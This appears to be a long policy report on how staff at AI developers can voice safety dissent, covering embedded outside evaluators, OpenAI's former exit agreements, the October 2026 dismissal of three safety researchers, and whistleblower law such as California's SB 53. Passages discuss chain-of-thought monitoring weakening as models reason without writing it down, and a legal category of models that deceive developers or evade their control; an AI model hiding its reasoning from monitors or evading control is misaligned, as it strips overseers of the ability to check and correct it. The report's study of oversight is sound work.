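METR has more access than any other evaluator. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. If SecureBio agreed with a worried biologist at Anthropic, the company could keep SecureBio's findings private.

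It is less clear whether Anthropic's staff can speak to METR in confidence. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This gives dissenters a legitimate way to speak to an outsider, but it does not guarantee that Anthropic won't ask who spoke.

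OpenAI had made less visible progress by mid-October. UA.News described its version only as a promise. Reuters had reported that week that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible as the talks went on.

### Dependence and security

Critics object that evaluators cannot be fully independent of a company that controls their access. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them, and may not invite back an evaluator who causes too much trouble. METR's admission about its OpenAI report shows that this pressure is real. In its defence, METR published a critical review when Anthropic could have vetoed it. This shows that Anthropic would tolerate a finding that the argument was weak but the risk was low. We don't know whether it would have tolerated the same criticism if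 METR had also found the risk to be high.

A law that requires outside review does not necessarily make the reviewer independent. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the developer still picks the auditor. The auditor checks compliance with the law and might never examine a disputed estimate.

Wider access also creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to steal data from the bank Capital One. Evaluators are attractive targets too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but a breach could do more harm if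 an evaluator held a developer's secrets on its own computers.

Security is a good reason to have outside evaluators work inside the company. As Charnock and colleagues point out, remote reviewers often need credentials that work over the internet, which an attacker could steal. Evaluators on site can use the developer's own laptops, and the company can log what they open and check what they take away. It can also ask them to agree to a waiting period before joining a competitor. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less likely to pass secrets to a rival than an ordinary employee, who may be free to go and work there directly.

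## Confidentiality rules and dismissals

An employee who wants to take a disagreement outside the company has to consider what she has promised to keep secret and how much money she could lose. Staff at AI developers owe their employer a duty of confidentiality, which covers things like model designs and unpublished test results and usually continues after they leave. Some have also signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Staff receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that may be worth far more than their salary.

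### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her summary. The blogger Hasnain quotes a separation letter from her later reporting, in which OpenAI required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, the equity they had already earned. According to Gizmodo, they could also lose that equity for criticising OpenAI.

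A non-disparagement clause restricts dissent much more than a duty of confidentiality does. An engineer bound only by confidentiality can say publicly that a published system card's conclusion does not follow from its figures. If she has signed a non-disparagement clause, she can't, even though the criticism would reveal nothing new. Because OpenAI's agreement was itself secret, outsiders could easily mistake the silence of former staff for satisfaction.

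Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. Few people would do the same, so the small number of public critics in those years is weak evidence of how many former employees had criticisms.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to take back equity. However, Business Insider reports that he had signed the incorporation papers, dated April 2023 and published by Vox, of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. The papers gave that company very broad power over former employees' holdings, though Altman's signature does not prove that he had read those passages. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team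 had noticed it only about a month earlier, but he had signed the separation letter himself.

OpenAI reversed its position within days. CNBC reported that the company promised former employees it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

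In July 2024, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they had filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Senators also pressed OpenAI about the old terms. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, thought the senators' requests were not enough to undo the chilling effect.

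### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter calling for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously.

The letter contained four requests to AI companies, which The Verge summarises. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They should offer a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They should let current and former staff raise concerns with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected. They should not retaliate against someone who publicly shares confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed.

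The fourth request drew the most criticism. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that leaks from leading AI companies can be dangerous even when well intended. He said the request would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary. He also worried that colleagues would stop trusting safety researchers with secrets, which would make safety work harder.

The signatories tried to limit the request to cases where other processes had failed, but that condition is hard to apply. Suppose the evaluator who thinks a 5% estimate should be 30% goes to Compliance, which closes its review with the figure unchanged. She may think the process failed, while the company thinks it worked and she lost the argument. Someone independent would have to decide between them, so the fourth request depends heavily on the second.

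### Why companies need some secrecy

AI developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A list of unfixed weaknesses in a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Rivals and foreign governments want model designs, and spying is a realistic threat. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI.

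A leak can also damage safety work. If competitors learn that a less transparent design makes a company's model more capable, they may rush to copy the design. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said that a leak the company suspected them of had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

These arguments support duties of confidentiality but do little to justify a ban on criticism. A former employee who says that a published safety argument is weak gives nothing useful to an attacker or a rival. The criticism may embarrass the company, sometimes unfairly, but the company can reply.

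### What a critic can still lose

OpenAI's 2024 release left confidentiality duties in place and excluded mutual non-disparagement clauses. It is unclear how many former employees still have a mutual clause. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people who had signed one were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns.

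Equity makes dissent expensive even without a special clause. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. Employees usually earn a grant in instalments. An engineer dismissed 18 months into a four-year, $6 million grant normally keeps the $2.25 million that has vested and loses the other $3.75 million. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, she could have lost the $2.25 million as well. OpenAI's reversal of those terms in 2024 protects only the vested portion. The company has since stopped making new employees wait six months before any equity vests, so someone who objects and leaves early may keep some equity.

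Employees of a private company also depend on it for chances to sell their shares. In October 2025, about 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each, according to CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*. About 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. Staff had to wait two years before they could sell. The inclusion of former employees matters because a company that shuts its critics out of such sales can pressure them even if it never takes their shares away.

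Anthropic has since gone public, and Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* mentions a possible OpenAI listing in early 2027. Once shares trade freely, former employees can usually sell them without the company's help, so they risk less money by criticizing it. The effect on current staff is less clear. Employees a few months from a listing have a strong reason to stay quiet until it is over. Afterwards, a leaked safety finding could move the share price, so the company may control information more tightly and colleagues may resent a critic who costs them money.

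### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model through its written chain of thought.

All three worried that this kind of monitoring was becoming less effective. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains the technical background. A language model passes information through a series of layers before it produces each token, or piece of text. GPT-6 Astra introduced a technique called recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers twice before writing anything. A model with 100 layers used twice may reason nearly as well as one with 200. But it may do more of its thinking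 without writing it down, and OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that monitorability had fallen substantially.

Staff disagreed about how serious this was. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to public concern by pointing out that the computation behind each token in Astra was at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. He too worried about where the industry was heading. Critics feared that later models would use the technique much more heavily.

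The most detailed account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal article from late October, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a copy with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

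Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

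METR published its report on August 26. On September 1, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the article "confused", but within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information.

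About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal gives the date as October 1, but that was also the day the news broke, so the meetings may have been slightly earlier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email.

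OpenAI's first public explanation for the firings was that the three employees had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct, as Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* reports. On October 7, a research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with recommendations the three had sent to its oversight bodies. The three published their letter the next day.

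In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to The Information and said they had acted within the company's norms. They asked OpenAI to preserve the monitorability of its models, set out clearly how staff may work with outsiders, and keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI replied on October 9 in a statement that Financial Express quotes in full. The company said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

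### What the two sides agree and disagree about

Both sides accept that the three researchers had openly challenged OpenAI on safety, which OpenAI says it valued. They also agree that working with outside safety organisations can be a legitimate part of a researcher's job, that OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email, and that the industry should preserve monitorability. They disagree about what the researchers did with their access and contacts, and why OpenAI dismissed them for it.

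| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outside evaluators | Some of the misconduct involved this work, but not all of it | They stayed within the mandates of their jobs | Which conversations the company objected to |
| Sensitive information | They violated clear policies more than once | They never shared confidential information outside the company | What the information was and which policies applied |
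| Use of Signal | The company had not approved it, but it was not the sole reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | Whether a written rule forbade it |
| The executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | What the company did object to |
| Motive | Raising safety concerns played no part | The stated reasons were a pretext | How the company reached its decision |

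Wang's case is particularly hard to understand. She says she had asked for her access to be removed nearly a year earlier, when she no longer needed it for recruiting, and that the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. If OpenAI did not mind the access itself, it may have thought she misused something she read. But it has not publicly accused her of this, and she says she shared nothing. In their letter, the three mention a rumour that a board-level memo was shared, and they say the company never put this allegation to them.

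OpenAI's explanations changed in emphasis but don't contradict one another. A company could believe that the three had mishandled information, done so repeatedly and used an unapproved app. But the explanations are so general that almost any set of facts could fit them. KJZZ reports that Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns.

The researchers have also not shown that OpenAI punished them for their views. Korbak believes he was fired for his warnings about monitorability. Balesni seems less certain. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as saying that part of him wished it had been only a badly executed investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. A third possibility, then, is that the company sincerely suspected the wrong people.

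### The disappearing messages

Many news reports say OpenAI found disappearing messages on the researchers' phones, and all of them appear to trace back to a late October Wall Street Journal article by Maxwell Zeff, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin. The Journal reported that some of the three researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni and Korbak say company leaders cited this as a reason for dismissing them.

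The Hans India's retelling simplified the story. It says OpenAI dismissed all three after discovering that they had enabled the feature, which makes enabling it look like the cause. It also claims that the original report did not identify whom they were talking to, although the Journal named Greenblatt. Neither version gives independent evidence of what the researchers did, so articles that repeat the claim still rely on a single investigation.

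The deleted messages are weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would want to delete their messages, but many people in the technology industry do so routinely to protect themselves from hackers. OpenAI still had a reasonable complaint if staff were discussing a sensitive investigation on channels where the company could keep no record. Deletion also hurt the researchers, who could no longer use the messages to show they had shared nothing improper.

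### Congress and the November agreements

On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the case. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

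The lawmakers described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. This claim goes beyond the evidence. The researchers deny sharing confidential information and describe their contact with outsiders as ordinary work. The lawmakers' questions were still good, since the answers would fill some of the largest gaps in the public account. Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI to reply by November 13, but it is unclear whether it did.

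The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on November 16 the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work as embedded assessors. The terms limit whom the assessors can talk to. Apollo has disclosed that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements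 over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This prevents OpenAI from hiding a concern entirely, but an employee with a minority view may still hesitate to speak if the company will learn of the conversation.

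These terms answer one of the researchers' complaints, because staff can now find out whether they have permission to talk to an assessor. But they make the rules clearer by making them stricter, and the people OpenAI approves may not be the ones who disagree with it. California sued OpenAI on the same day, but the lawsuit may not produce new evidence about the dismissals. It concerns the company's safeguards and its public claims about safety, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

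### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over an alleged leak after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov had also worked on that team before moving to research on reasoning.

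Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident he sent it to some board members, and OpenAI formally warned him. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material. When he asked what was confidential in it, he says, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, by 2027 or 2028. He also says OpenAI told him that it dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

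OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Neither side has published the documents that would settle the matter.

Like Aschenbrenner, Balesni discussed a safety concern with a board member and shared a document with an outsider after removing what he considered sensitive. In both cases, the employee and the company may have honestly disagreed about what counted as a secret. An employee is a poor final judge of this, because a line that looks harmless to a safety researcher may reveal something important to a competitor.

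One difference is that Aschenbrenner says he learned exactly what he had done wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that this made OpenAI look worse, and suggests that the experience may have influenced how it handled the 2026 case. If so, the company has learned to say less, which protects it from criticism but also makes it impossible to tell whether a dismissal was justified. Mowshowitz acknowledges that employers have legal, ethical and practical reasons to withhold such details.

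### Enforcing a rule or punishing dissent?

An employee may have broken a confidentiality rule, and her manager may enforce it only because she is a nuisance. So even proof that the three mishandled information would not fully explain why they were dismissed.

Written rules would be the easiest evidence to check. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but Korbak and his colleagues say the company was still developing them during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could publish the relevant policies, with the dates on which staff received them, without revealing anything about the three. If a policy from before August told staff to use only approved apps with outside evaluators, the company's case would be stronger. Anthropic's rule for METR's embedded team is clearer, since it excludes only certain categories of information, such as model architectures. But a clear rule can still hamper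 oversight, because the dispute over monitorability is largely about architecture and the evaluators might not hear about the change that worried the researchers most.

It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. The company interviewed others in its leak investigation, and some of them may have used Signal too. If those people were less critical of the company and kept their jobs, that would suggest dissent played a part.

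Whether a pattern of dismissals suggests retaliation depends heavily on which employees are compared. In a hypothetical case, 40 employees have used an unapproved app to talk to outsiders, and 10 of them are public critics of the company. The company dismisses three of the 40, all of them critics. If it had chosen the three at random, all three would be critics only about 1% of the time. But if only 12 of the 40 had talked to the suspected leaker, and 9 of those 12 were critics because people who worry about safety tend to know one another, a random choice of three from the 12 would yield three critics about 38% of the time, and the dismissals would be weak evidence of retaliation.

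The timing gives some support to each side. The three had raised concerns for months without losing their jobs, and OpenAI had an ordinary reason to investigate after a news article appeared to reveal a secret. But the dismissals also came about five weeks after METR's embarrassing report and within three weeks of public posts in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% and Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does. There were so many arguments and incidents that summer that dismissals on almost any date would have closely followed some act of dissent. Internal messages from before the leak would be more informative, especially any in which executives discussed how to get rid of the three or defended them.

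Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI has similar control over what the public learns about these dismissals, because it holds nearly all the evidence. An independent reviewer could examine that evidence without making it public. For example, the board's Safety and Security Committee could appoint a lawyer acceptable to both sides to read the investigation file and hear from the three who were dismissed. The lawyer would publish only a conclusion on whether they broke a rule that existed at the time and whether the company treated others the same way. METR would be a poor choice of reviewer, because it was involved in the events and has since hired Greenblatt.

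A review would take OpenAI some time and might embarrass it. But the dismissals may be discouraging dissent whether or not they were justified. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. That is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure they are not doing the same.

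## What the law protects

Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid. An employee who thinks her company punished her for dissent therefore usually needs a statute that makes her report a protected disclosure, one the employer may not retaliate against. Traditional whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report violations of the law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that these laws did not help the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

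*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI development more transparent. Three months later, California enacted SB 53, which includes such protection.

### Whom and what SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

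The whistleblower section protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A biologist who tests models for weapons knowledge is clearly covered, while a salesperson who hears about her results probably isn't. There are arguments for and against covering an engineer who works on the product but sometimes helps with safety tests.

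Early drafts were much broader and would have covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, which also reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The final definition also doesn't mention former employees. A former employee might therefore struggle to use this law if a company shut her out of a share sale because of something she had told the authorities.

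The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
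- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information available in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage.

This definition excludes much of what staff argue about. If a criminal gang uses a model to write attack code but directs the attack itself, the part about cyberattacks probably does not apply, because humans are overseeing the model. An engineer who thinks that GPT-6 Astra's filters are too weak against professional criminals might therefore have no protection, while a colleague who fears that Astra will attack hospitals on its own might be protected. An employee who thinks a model is dangerously persuasive would have trouble fitting her concern into any of the three categories.

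Concerns about child safety would also be difficult to fit under SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues describe the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she could prove that OpenAI punished her for objecting, SB 53 would probably not help her, because her concerns were about a different kind of harm from those the law covers.

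### Which reports SB 53 protects

One of the two grounds for protection is that a covered employee has reasonable cause to believe her information shows that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This is the most useful provision for someone who simply thinks an assessment is wrong, because she does not have to claim that anyone broke a rule. Her belief must be reasonable, but it does not have to be correct.

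The other is that the developer has violated SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company's framework promises a certain test before release and the company skips it, the company has broken the law as well as its own policy. A vaguely worded framework gives employees fewer violations to report. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

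The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also forbids contracts and policies that prevent such reports, so an exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general.

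The list of protected recipients leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though members of the public can report critical safety incidents to it. It also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR, even when the evaluators are working inside the company. A compliance officer whose job has little to do with critical safety incidents may not be a "covered employee", so it is unclear whether every report to a compliance department is protected.

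An older California statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills some of these gaps. It protects employees in any job who reasonably believe that a company has broken a law and report it to a government agency or to someone above them. Under SB 53, staff who are not covered employees can still use the older statute to report violations of the new one. The salesperson could report a false safety claim, but section 1102.5 would not protect her for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

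### The anonymous channel and monthly updates

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that such a danger or violation exists, a lower standard than the reasonable cause she would need to sue over retaliation. The company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response.

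The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a report does not go to any officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing. This may be the most valuable part of the law for a dissenter. OpenAI's own policy lets its Compliance team decide whether a safety concern goes to the board, but a report that meets the statutory conditions must go to the board. The directors might still see it too late, because a report made in the second week of January may not reach them until late March, and the company could release the model before then.

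SB 53 does not require the company to explain its technical reasoning. If an employee reports that testers stopped testing a model too early, the company could tell her in the first month that experts are reviewing the matter, and in the second that they have finished and it will take no action. That would probably satisfy the duty to update her, even though she would not know why the company rejected her argument.

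The attorney general must produce an annual report, starting in January 2027, with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. This will give outsiders their first official indication of how often staff use the law. The annual report will not include concerns that stay inside the companies.

### Proving retaliation

A covered employee who sues must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her protected report was a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The report need not have been the main reason.

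The company then has to meet a much higher standard. It must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate and independent reasons. Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator for using an unapproved messaging app two weeks after she reports a danger to the attorney general. An email in which her manager complains about the report might be enough for her to meet the first test. The company could still win by showing that it had dismissed five other people for using the same app. If it had only warned them, it would probably lose.

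These rules would help an employee in a case like the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, where the company holds most of the evidence. But she would first have to show that she made a protected report, and talking to METR would probably not qualify.

A covered employee can also ask for a temporary court order that might reinstate her while the case continues. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. A quick order could be worth more than a favourable judgment three years later to an employee whose equity vests monthly.

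Lawyers disagree about how much money an employee could recover under the Act. It authorises the court to award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, but does not specify what damages are available. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the Act for omitting compensatory and punitive damages and a deadline for suing. A law firm's article on Mondaq, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections For Employees In The AI Sector*, states that employees may seek damages as well as injunctions and fees. The Act's remedies add to those in other laws, which supports the law firm's reading, but an employee deciding whether to risk several million dollars of equity would want more certainty.

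Under the Act, large developers that break their own framework or make a false statement face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. San Francisco Public Press reports that an earlier version would have set fines for catastrophic incidents at $10 million. The bad publicity would probably matter more than either amount to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

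### Federal rules already in force

The United States has no general federal law for AI whistleblowers, but securities law protects some of them. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone who reports a possible violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue over retaliation and recover double back pay. If her information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, she may also receive 10% to 30% of the money. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who has told only her manager cannot rely on it.

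The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected fraud internally, but mainly at companies with publicly traded shares. Anthropic's staff gained this additional protection when the company went public, and OpenAI's staff would gain it if their company did the same.

These laws prohibit deceiving investors. A company that tells investors it has completed a safety test when it hasn't may be committing fraud if the test would matter to their decision, but a model being dangerous is not in itself a violation. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions two investment advisers who settled SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. The article also points to the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and share in the money recovered. A false safety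 claim in a contract to supply a model to a federal agency might count as such fraud.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from hindering people from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as public ones. The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in 2024 could argue that the agreements themselves were illegal because they discouraged staff from contacting the agency. They did not need to show that the company had misled investors about a model.

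Employees also worry that a company will sue them for revealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. For example, she may show a lawyer internal test results that contradict a published claim, but the immunity does not cover posting them online or breaking into a computer system to get them. An employee who reports a dangerous but lawful release cannot count on the immunity, because she must suspect a violation.

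### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would extend protection to AI workers nationwide. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. It would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and of an "AI violation". An AI violation includes breaches of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

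That last part would help dissenters a great deal. It has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and it doesn't require a particular kind of weapon or attack. An employee who thought a chatbot was driving vulnerable users to suicide could argue that the company had failed to respond to a specific danger. But a court would have to decide what counts as an appropriate response, and companies would argue that it is enough for qualified executives to have considered the danger and accepted it.

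The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors and colleagues with authority to act. Like SB 53, it does not list journalists or outside evaluators. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and a jury. An employee who won would receive reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The company could not make her give up these rights in a contract or require private arbitration first.

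| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Which dangers count? | Catastrophic risks, as the Act defines them | Any substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| Which violations count? | Violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law related to AI |
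| Can she tell Congress? | The Act lists only "a federal authority" | Yes |
| Must the company run an anonymous channel? | Yes, if it is a large developer | No |
| What can she recover? | Injunctions and legal fees, with damages uncertain | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal fees |

The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and 22 organisations signed a letter supporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions has jurisdiction over it. Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and that it was still pending on November 5. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, a sponsor will have to reintroduce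 it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) explains that Democrats will then control both chambers. That may not change the bill's prospects much, because it already has support in both parties.

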